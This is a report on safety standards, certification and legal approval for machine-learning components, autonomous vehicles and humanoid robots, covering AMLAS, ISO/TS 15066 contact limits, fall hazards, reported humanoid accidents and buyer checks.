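Technical standards specify what work developers must do and what they must document. IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) requires engineers to analyse the hazards, give each safety function an integrity level, and use stricter development methods at higher levels. It also sets requirements for later software changes and for tools such as compilers and test programs. Developers decide how these general requirements apply to their product, unless their industry has its own version of the standard.

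ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for cars. It covers only faults and specifically excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, which means how well they work when nothing is broken.

Both standards are under revision. IEC (2026) lists changes to the software part of IEC 61508, including new requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after a change. These requirements matter for machines that receive frequent updates. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the new edition in early 2027. UL Solutions' *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), an article in Chinese by a testing and certification company, predicted that the third edition of ISO 26262 would adapt the software requirements to machine learning and add guidance on training data.

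### Standards for functional insufficiencies and learned components

Car developers use ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process. Engineers assess each risk, look for conditions that could trigger it, and change the design if the car would respond badly. They then test for known and unknown dangers, and go back to the design if the remaining risk is too high.

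The ISO (2022) standard covers foreseeable misuse and mistakes by remote operators, but not cyberattacks. Borg and colleagues point out that the developer still has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It describes properties of an AI system that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. However, ISO (2024) notes that the document does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which developers use to detect pedestrians. Developers therefore have to choose the measurements and pass marks themselves.

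Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes three ways AI can relate to a safety function: it can be part of the function, such as a network that triggers the brakes; it can control a machine guarded by an ordinary safety function, such as a light beam that stops a robot arm; or it can help engineers develop the function. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses. According to DIN, the German standards body, developers are meant to apply TS 22440 together with the existing functional safety standards.

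UL 4600 focuses on whether the safety case is complete. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a case based on claims and includes long lists of prompts, or topics that developers might otherwise forget. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that nobody supervises the machine during normal operation. It also covers maintenance and encounters with people outside the vehicle. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so he supports safety cases even though he criticizes developers' safety claims. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so a developer could answer every prompt and still choose a weak safety target.

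In late 2026, most of these documents were changing or unfinished.

| Document | Version in use | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition, 2010 | IEC gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the software part |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | ISO gives 14 October 2026 as the start of a 12-week ballot on Part 8 |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | ISO began to study a working draft on 3 July 2026 |
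| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | ISO registered Part 1 of a full ISO 8800 series on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | TS 22440 is to replace it |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | None | ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | No fourth edition yet |

A developer can follow detailed, long-established rules for the brakes but must rely on much looser guidance for the network that determines when to apply them.

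### What older standards assume about software

Engineers wrote the older standards for software that people design line by line. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard, contrasts such software with machine learning, in which the design comes from data and people cannot directly understand it. Three of the older standards' assumptions are hard to satisfy with machine learning.

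An engineer can specify that a valve must open when tank pressure exceeds 8 bar, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian might look like. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify a "semantic gap". Developers fill much of the gap with training examples, but they have very few examples of the rare events that matter most for safety.

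According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers of aviation software must trace its behaviour to documented requirements and test that it meets each one. An auditor can then find the line of code that opens a valve and the requirement it implements. But in a self-driving car's neural network with 50 million numerical weights, no particular weight makes the car yield to wheelchair users.

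**Meaningful code coverage.** Testers measure how much of a program their tests have run. The valve program has two branches, so one test at 7 bar and one at 9 bar cover it completely. A neural network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single picture may run nearly all of it. Testers could therefore report almost 100% coverage without testing the network on a picture of a pedestrian. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's internal units the tests activate. This is more informative, but a unit can be active whether the network's answer is right or wrong.

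Despite these problems, the older standards still apply to parts of a machine with learned components, including the program that runs the network, the computer it runs on, and any simple monitor that can overrule the network. But following them exactly would produce little evidence about whether the network recognises people.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, uses evidence about data and performance in place of much of the missing evidence about code. It has six stages, and developers can repeat earlier ones when a later one reveals a problem.

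1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out what the rest of the machine needs from the learned component. In one example, when a car is 50 m from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. If a separate sensor without machine learning shares the job, the requirement can be less demanding.
2. **Safety requirements.** The engineers translate this into something they can measure. For instance, the network must place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and in all expected lighting. Experts review the requirements, or simulate a system that meets them, to check that they would keep people safe.
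3. **Data.** The developers specify what the data must include and how accurate the labels must be. They then prepare separate sets for training, internal tests and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and use the internal test data to check whether it meets the requirements.
5. **Verification.** They test it on data that has not influenced its training in any way, and may also use mathematical proof.
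6. **Deployment.** They install the network in the machine and test the whole system in its operational design domain.

The developers also write an argument for each stage, stating its assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties. Together, these arguments form the safety case for the component.

The data stage deserves the attention it gets. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose reported accuracy might not hold for women, because 93.6% of its training data came from men. They also cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements over labels by discussion rather than majority vote.

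The figures in the examples are not safety targets. A network with an accuracy of 0.93 gets 7% of its answers wrong, so whoever writes the argument has to explain how the rest of the machine handles those errors. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that some mistakes matter more than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its argument assumes that engineers gave the component the right requirements. The safety case for the whole machine has to justify that assumption. A detector could satisfy the requirement about pedestrians at crossings and still miss someone like the woman in Tempe, who was not at a crossing. The method also focuses mainly on supervised learning that ends before the machine enters service, and Hawkins and colleagues expect only parts of it to help with other kinds of learning.

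Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by anyone other than its developers. AMLAS requires 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though they kept the operating domain as simple as they could.

The team also ran into problems that following a list of stages does not solve. Simulated data was a particularly weak source of negative examples (pictures without a pedestrian), presumably because a simulator has far fewer odd-looking objects than a real street. The whole team also had to agree on the formula for choosing the best network, because it involved judging trade-offs, such as how many false alarms to accept for one fewer miss.

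Borg and colleagues concluded that their evidence was sufficient, and published the software and the safety case for others to check. But their conclusion applies only to a simulated car, so it cannot show how well AMLAS would work for a robotaxi in a city, where the developers would have to cover far more situations. Borg and colleagues also cite researchers who think it is still an open question how to decide whether a safety case covers a particular concern well enough.

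### Aviation's narrower approach

Aviation regulators are introducing machine learning more gradually. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person, and advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. Its first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover only the first two levels. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

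EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper on advanced automation and took comments until 12 August. The paper explores how developers might show that such systems can be trusted, but an airline cannot use it as permission to remove the pilot.

SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly writing the planned aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The 2025 draft allows only supervised learning, and the model may not keep learning in service. Developers must also assess what would happen if the function failed. Aviation grades functions from level A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to level E, for failures with no effect on safety. The draft excludes learned components from levels A and B. At level C, the most serious it allows, a failure would significantly reduce safety and might injure people, but should not kill them.

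This restriction makes statistical sense because a test programme can confirm that a system meets the failure limit for level C, but not the one for level A. Aviation regulators expect failures of level C severity to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, while the limit at level A is once in a billion hours.

A similar restriction on robotaxis would exclude any network whose mistakes could kill a pedestrian, unless a separate safeguard made those mistakes much less dangerous. None of the car standards described above has such a rule. An airliner usually has trained pilots who can continue without the learned component, whereas a robotaxi cannot drive without detecting its surroundings. The aviation approach is therefore safer but would probably delay robotaxis for many years.

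Aviation's standard is also late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and SAE and EUROCAE aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in 2027.

### What a certificate attests

Developers can ask an outside organisation to confirm that they have followed a standard. ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify products, so a certificate that mentions an ISO number comes from another organisation. The certificate may cover the developer's process, one component or the whole machine.

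| Subject | Example of an issuer | What the certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A national testing laboratory | Whether a particular product is safe |
| Component | A private inspection company | Whether the rest of the machine is safe |
| Whole machine | A government authority | Whether it is safe in other conditions or after major changes |

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) cites the certification from the LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, as an example of a quality standard for machine-learning processes. A certified company has shown that it works methodically, but it could still produce a poor detector.

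*Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the software company Gofore, explains that manufacturers often have the TÜVs, a group of inspection companies with German roots, assess parts developed under IEC 61508. These parts can be used in many machines, so each machine's manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same thing again. But the assessment applies to the part under stated conditions, and the machine's manufacturer has to show that the machine meets them.

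Marketing can blur these distinctions. Suppose a company buys a safety controller certified to level 3, which means it has a dangerous failure less than once in 10 million hours, and advertises a "level 3 certified robot". If the robot's camera network fails to detect a person once in 1,000 hours, the robot will fail about that often too. The controller reliably stops the motors when it receives a signal, but the network doesn't send one when it misses someone. The claim "developed in accordance with ISO 26262" can be even weaker, because a company may make it without any outside check.

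A buyer should ask to see the certificate itself and check exactly which product, software version and conditions it covers. If the robot's network has changed since the assessment, the buyer also needs to know whether the assessor examined the new version.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson, who helped develop STPA, has argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks they should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

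Suppose a safe robot passes an easy test 99% of the time and a dangerous robot passes it 95% of the time. Ten passes in a row multiply the odds that the robot is safe by only 1.5, even though they look impressive in a safety case. One pass on a harder test that a dangerous robot fails half the time would double the odds. A team that wants to finish its safety case has a motive to choose the easy test.

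The best-known failed safety case was written for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. A careful safety case might have saved the crew, so the disaster is evidence against careless safety cases more than against the method. But it also shows that extensive documentation can reassure people about an unsafe machine.

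One remedy is an independent assessment of the case. IEC says the new edition of IEC 61508 will specify levels of independence for this work. Formal independence is not enough, however. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser for approving the work without checking it properly. An assessor also needs enough time and expertise, access to the raw results, and a contract that does not depend on a favourable answer.

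Developers can also record the strongest counter-evidence next to each claim. In the delivery robot's safety case, they would have to list "no children in the tests" as a defeater and explain how they had dealt with it. This makes gaps harder to hide, but people who believe in their product may list only defeaters they can easily answer, so someone outside the team should add to the list.

UL 4600 also calls for developers to attach measurable indicators to their claims, so that operating data can prove a claim wrong. If the claim about the delivery robots' cameras is true, they should miss at most 35 people a week at 5,000 encounters a day. The developers could count how often the scanner stops a robot for someone the camera missed. A count of 70 in a week would almost certainly mean the claim is false, even if nobody had been hurt.

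An indicator can miss the same problems as the safety case, though. In the toddler example, the cameras miss 70 toddlers a week, and the scanners catch only 35 of those. If the cameras missed nobody else, the count would stay exactly at its limit while the robots failed to yield to the other 35. The developers would also need to check a sample of video recordings or reports from the public.

There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies reduces accidents. Industries that adopt safety cases usually change other rules at the same time, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of similar machines released with and without safety cases. Outsiders can at least check the indicators if the developer publishes them.

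## Certifying robots that work among people

Direct measurement can provide part of the safety case for robots that share a workplace with people, because standards specify how hard a machine may strike each part of the body. Standards committees developed these limits for factory robot arms. The limits are much harder to apply to a humanoid robot, which falls over when someone switches it off.

### How a robot arm works safely beside people

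The oldest safeguard is a fence. If someone opens its gate, the arm loses power and stays off until a person outside resets it. Where workers have to come close, a laser scanner can take the place of the fence and stop the arm as they approach. It must react while the person is still at least this far away:

distance = person's travel + arm's travel + allowance for sensor errors

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 0.64 m and the arm 0.25 m, so with an allowance of 0.2 m, the required separation is about 1.1 m. If the arm moves at only 0.25 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds after reacting, about 0.6 m is enough. Many installations therefore slow the arm when someone comes near and stop it only if they come even closer.

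If people have to touch the arm during normal work, engineers limit its speed and force so that a collision does not injure anyone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives the limits. For the chest it allows 140 N if the arm pins someone against a wall, and twice that, 280 N, for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

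The speed limit is calculated by treating the chest as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the approach, ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), m₁ is the effective mass of the person's upper body and m₂ that of the robot. This gives a limit of F / √(μk), where F is the force limit and k the stiffness of the chest. The specification gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg for the chest. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. Then μ is 10.9 kg, and with a force limit of 280 N the speed limit is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 m/s.

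| Effective mass of the robot | Highest speed | Force on the chest at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 1.06 m/s | 264 N |
| 15 kg | 0.54 m/s | 522 N |
| 80 kg | 0.34 m/s | 816 N |

The last row crudely treats a heavy humanoid as one rigid mass, but it suggests that such a robot could exceed the limit by bumping into someone at an easy walking pace.

Pressure has a separate limit, which is 240 N/cm² for a brief blow to the breastbone, so a force of 280 N is too much if it acts on less than about 1.2 cm². A robot that strikes with a sharp corner can therefore fail a test that it would pass at the same speed with a padded surface.

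The force limits come from a survey of published injury research and aim to prevent even minor injuries. The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small metal surface against 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Neither limit necessarily protects a child or someone with brittle bones. Changing only the body mass in the formula can give a misleading result. If a child's upper body had an effective mass of 10 kg, the permitted speed would rise to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily, but it would fall to 0.36 m/s if the child could also tolerate only half the force.

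The specification allows no brief blows to the face or skull, so engineers have to prevent them. Preventing them is easier among adults at a workbench than in a shopping centre, where a robot hand swinging at an adult's waist height may be level with a five-year-old's face.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation in a workplace. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the third edition of the first part. It adds rules on cybersecurity, makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and divides robots into two classes with different requirements. It also specifies how to measure stopping time and distance, and how to find the maximum force of a Class I robot. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial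 robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

The committee moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the second part, because whether people can safely work with a robot depends on what it is doing. An arm that meets every force limit with a foam gripper is dangerous with a knife. The new edition therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot", and ISO states that engineers can validate only a particular application as collaborative. Many brochures still use the term, but it is not evidence that the robot is safe for a buyer's task.

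The edition also applies only where employers keep the public out and everyone present is a working adult. It would not cover a humanoid robot in a shop, even one as stable as a robot arm on a fixed base.

### What happens when a balancing robot loses power

If an industrial arm loses power, its brakes lock and it stays where it is. A two-legged robot stands up only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power creates a new hazard. If a robot weighs 80 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the energy available in a fall is

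80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 J

The robot's centre of mass ends up perhaps 0.1 m above the floor, so the fall releases nearer 630 J. This is still more than seven times the kinetic energy at top speed of the delivery robot discussed earlier.

If the joints lock, the robot falls like a rigid post. The top of a uniform post 1.8 m tall hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8), or 7.3 m/s, which is over 13 times the contact speed allowed for the 15 kg arm. The fall takes about 1.3 seconds from a lean of 5 degrees. An alert adult could probably step aside in that time, but a toddler or a patient in bed could not.

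The robot could instead stop walking and keep its motors on to stay upright. But its safety would then depend on the same sensors, battery and balancing software that may have caused the emergency. No single fallback suits every failure, as is also the case for a robotaxi that has to either stop or pull over.

### How makers try to prevent or soften a fall

Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg). In a Wall Street Journal report from summer 2026, which Mint reprinted, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that one could "fall over and crush you". The report also describes several makers' solutions.

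| Approach | Evidence that it helps | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled collapse | The maker's description | Someone is at the robot's feet, or its joints no longer respond |
| Kneeling before switching off | A simple energy calculation | The robot loses power before it can kneel |
| Wheeled base | The physics of a low centre of mass | The robot tips under a load, or drives into someone |
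| Cage | Long use with industrial arms | Someone goes inside |

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kg (176 pounds). Its founder, David Reger, said that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. This should keep it from striking people farther away, and joints that resist the motion could absorb some of the fall's energy. But Reger gave no test results, and the hardest case is a failure that disables the joints needed for a controlled collapse.

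Kneeling works on the same principle but takes longer. If the 80 kg robot first lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m, the energy available in a fall drops from about 706 J to 392 J. Kneeling suits a low battery or a planned shutdown, when the motors still have a few seconds of power, but it won't help much if the robot trips.

Dexmate, a company near San Francisco, puts its robots on wheels and keeps the battery and electronics in the base. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin said, "It will not fall." That is plausible for a robot at rest, but too strong for one carrying something. Suppose a 100 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.4 m above the floor and 0.3 m behind the front edge of its wheels. It would tip forward only if it braked harder than about 7.4 m/s². With a 15 kg box held 1.8 m above the floor and 0.9 m in front of its centre of mass, it would tip at about 3.1 m/s². An emergency stop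 could then tip the robot over unless the software limits its braking or reach.

Agility, an American robot maker, has its robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. A cage is the best-tested safeguard, but it gives up most of the benefit of a robot that can move among people. It also fails if someone enters while the machine is running. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes such a case from 2018. A worker had adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, asked the operator to restart the machines and watched two cycles. During the third, the worker walked into the cell, and a robot struck and killed them.

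Other companies are trying to keep the robot from endangering anyone. Fort Robotics combines data from sensors on the robot and around the workspace, which could reveal a person the robot's own cameras miss. Nvidia has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who leads this work at Nvidia, said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. Doing so could prevent needless stops, but it also makes the two systems less independent.

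### The planned standard for balancing robots

Existing standards do not fully cover industrial robots that move around and actively balance themselves. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, which reproduces for British readers a proposal for a new standard, notes that ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around. ISO 13482, for robots that serve people, does not apply in factories.

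The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. Defining the category by balance avoids the need to define "humanoid". According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, said the industry found it hard to agree on a definition.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A dancing robot that someone steers by remote control in a shopping centre could therefore fall outside the standard for both reasons.

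ISO approved the project in May 2025. *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists it as a working draft from June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Two votes normally follow, one on the draft international standard and one on the final draft, and each requires approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026).

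Franklin gave an approximate publication date of May 2028, and Mint reports that the expert panel expects to publish by mid-2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved. Three years is quick for a standard, given how long the revision of ISO 10218 took, but most committees don't have to write rules for a product that is changing this fast. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China alone made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that an official expected over 100,000 for the year.

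ISO's forthcoming standard for balancing robots will cover only the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on installing these robots in a particular workplace, where much of the danger arises. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that European standards bodies began a parallel project in January 2026, which could eventually help makers meet European machinery law. Makers of robots on stable wheeled bases will need a different document, which ISO is drafting for industrial mobile robots other than balancing ones.

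### Service robots outside the factory

For robots in homes, shops and hospitals, the ISO 25785-1 draft refers makers to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable assistants and machines that carry people. A revision extends it to service robots in general. The 2014 edition relies largely on each maker's own risk assessment and, unlike ISO/TS 15066, has no table of permissible contact forces, so two makers could follow the same procedure and allow very different contact forces.

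Some flexibility is reasonable, because a robot that lifts a patient must press harder than one that carries a tray. But without limits or a test method, an inspector has little basis for rejecting a maker's judgement. The lack of data on children and frail people makes it hard to develop either quickly.

Standards committees are drafting test methods for parts of the problem. ISO's *Robotics — Performance test methods for components of service robots* is a draft on testing outer covers that detect contact and absorb shocks. DIN's *Robotics* lists a final draft on testing how well legged service robots walk. These documents will make products easier to compare, but a test method alone does not set the minimum acceptable result.

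*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards. It also found that researchers were slow to take up changes in the main safety standards.

### China's humanoid standards

China has moved faster than ISO in organising standards specifically for humanoids. It presented its first national system of humanoid standards at a meeting in Beijing on 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutions and companies helped develop the system, according to Коммерсантъ's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов*, a Russian newspaper report based on the Xinhua news agency. The system has six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. 24 часа's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian report, adds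 that the computing part covers how developers handle data and train and deploy models, which older robot standards barely address.

In August, the Chinese government published draft guidelines for a national system of humanoid robot standards and invited comments until 23 September. Such a system is mainly a plan for which standards to write. Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) reports that more than 100 humanoid standards were in preparation or under study in China and abroad. The draft guidelines call for common ways to grade what robots can do, a unique identifier for each robot, and rules on testing and safety. The government aims to have a coordinated system by 2028, about when ISO 25785-1 is due.

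On 2 December, China's industry ministry said it would seek comments on a proposal for a mandatory ethics standard. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots, avoid encouraging emotional dependence and obtain the user's explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact. Global Times also mentions rules on privacy and accountability, but no limits on contact force and no fall test. A tamper-proof identifier would help investigators trace a robot after an accident, but it would not reduce the force of a kick.

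### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in summer 2026 that they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. In August, a case from the previous November attracted wide attention. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reports that a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and that she lost four teeth and needed three stitches. Most people would call that a serious injury, so the makers' statement was too favourable, even if none of them had heard of the case.

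The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and used the controls wrongly. He was still in training, and there was no rigid barrier. The company running the show said the robot was made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. 胡 (2026) reports in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, that the museum and the girl's parents settled after more than nine months.

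In the best-known American case, in early 2026, a dancing robot at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. Accounts of the cause differ. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, cites an employee who said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. According to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, the restaurant told NBC News that the robot had not malfunctioned and that staff had moved it closer to a table at a guest's request. Both accounts could be true. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, reports no injuries but describes an employee holding the robot back while apparently searching for its controls in a phone app.

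Most of the other reported cases also happened at shows or demonstrations:

- In February 2026, a robot in a Chengdu shopping centre left its planned path and knocked over an elderly person, who suffered soft-tissue injuries, as 中国新闻周刊 reports.
- In March, a boy in Linyi climbed over a safety line and a robot's leg struck him in the middle of a martial arts routine. The rental company said that the robot could not promptly interrupt a routine once it had received the command, according to 胡.
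- On 21 March, a Unitree robot in Shaanxi swung its arms as it approached the audience and hit a boy in the face. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes the video.
- On 1 June, a robot in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that there were no clear barriers and that, according to his mother, he was not seriously harmed. She also complained that staff reacted slowly, NDTV reports.
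- In September, a robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports that he was unhurt.
- On 8 October, a dancing robot in Medellín, Colombia, knocked down a streamer and later smashed a glass cabinet. 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026), a post by a Chinese technology site, reports no serious injury.

The better-documented reports of robots attacking people suggest that a robot performed a fixed routine, or an operator gave the wrong command, while someone stood too close. These robots were still experimental, but their owners had put them in public without enough barriers or attendants. This explanation is simpler than the one in Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), which attributes most such incidents to faults in software or calibration.

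The robots also struck much harder than the contact limits allow. If a robot's foot and lower leg have an effective mass of 3 kg and move at 5 m/s, the formula gives a force of about 1,300 N on an adult's chest, nearly five times the limit. Even a fairly light robot can strike this hard. The Unitree G1, involved in several of these cases, weighs 35 kg.

These cases do not give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many hours the robots spend in front of audiences. Small accidents also seldom make the news, though a former rental worker told Yicai that colleagues' robots had bumped into children at shows. But a few injuries among tens of thousands of robots do not show that humanoids are unusually dangerous, and industrial arms have killed workers. The cases are more useful for identifying missing safeguards, because a line on the floor and a slow stop command failed in similar ways in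 different cities.

### What a buyer or inspector can ask for now

Even without a dedicated standard, a buyer can ask the maker to test the robot where it will work. The buyer should first request a written risk assessment that identifies who will be present. An assessment based on adult workers is not enough if children may come near the robot.

The buyer can ask for measurements of contact force and pressure for every part of the robot that could hit someone, taken at its highest speed and with its heaviest load. The body stiffness values and contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 are a reasonable starting point for healthy adults, and blows to the head should be impossible. If the maker can't show that the robot meets these requirements, the robot needs a barrier.

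A stop test should cover the worst moment, such as the middle of a kick. An inspector can press the emergency button, disconnect the remote control and block a camera, measuring how far the robot moves after each. The button should be within an attendant's reach, not in a phone app. A robot that can't interrupt a routine should not perform near the public.

The inspector should also ask to see a balancing robot fall. The maker can cut the power while the robot stands, walks, turns and carries a load, and mark where every part lands. Even if 30 varied falls all stay within the marked area, the chance of a wider fall could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence, so the area should have a generous margin. Parts can also come off, as when Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg in a fall during a kung fu demonstration in October 2026, according to Mint.

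A tape barrier has to stand much farther from the robot than a rigid one, because a child can run through it. Suppose a child does so at 2 m/s, the attendant takes 1.5 seconds to press the button and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. The child covers 4 m in that time, so if the robot can kick or step 1.5 m from its mark, the tape has to be at least 5.5 m from the mark. A rigid barrier that a child can't climb could stand about 2 m from the mark, if the robot can't reach or fall over it.

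Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, also recommends limits on joint force and range of movement, along with safety training for operators. He said many shows skip these limits to make the performance more impressive. Buyers should ask to see the settings and training records. In Xiangyang, the girl's family repeatedly asked for proof of the operator's qualifications and training, but nobody produced any.

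A certificate is useful if it covers the machine being sold. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS had certified its MR-1 arm to ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls. The arm uses built-in proximity sensors instead of a fence. Its safety functions have performance level d, meaning less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The company says the technology lays a foundation for safe humanoids, but the certificate covers a robot arm that does not need to balance. A buyer considering a humanoid with the same sensors should ask for separate evidence about falling, and for new contact and stop tests whenever an update changes how the robot moves.

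## Obtaining legal permission to operate

A company needs legal permission to release an autonomous machine to the public, even if a certificate satisfies its buyers. Governments grant this permission for vehicles in two main ways. Type approval requires an authority to examine a vehicle model before anyone may sell or use it. Self-certification lets the manufacturer declare that its vehicle meets the rules, and the authority checks only afterwards.

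### Approval before sale or checks afterwards

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, gives the EU as an example of type approval and the United States as an example of self-certification. In the EU, the manufacturer has to convince the authority before the car can go on the market. In the United States, the car may already be carrying passengers when the authority begins to investigate. If the manufacturer disputes the result, the authority may have to prove its case in court.

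The order matters because the public is exposed to the car while the authority investigates. If a company puts 1,000 self-certified robotaxis on the road, each driving 150 miles a day, the fleet will cover about 27 million miles during a six-month investigation. At the 2025 US rate, human drivers would kill about 0.3 people over the same distance, so a fleet ten times as dangerous would kill about three. If the fleet were instead 20% safer than human drivers, keeping it off the road for those six months would lead to 0.06 more deaths on average.

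Delaying a small, new fleet to check its safety does little harm. The delay does more harm when approval takes years, or when there is already good evidence that the cars would save lives.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules are in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

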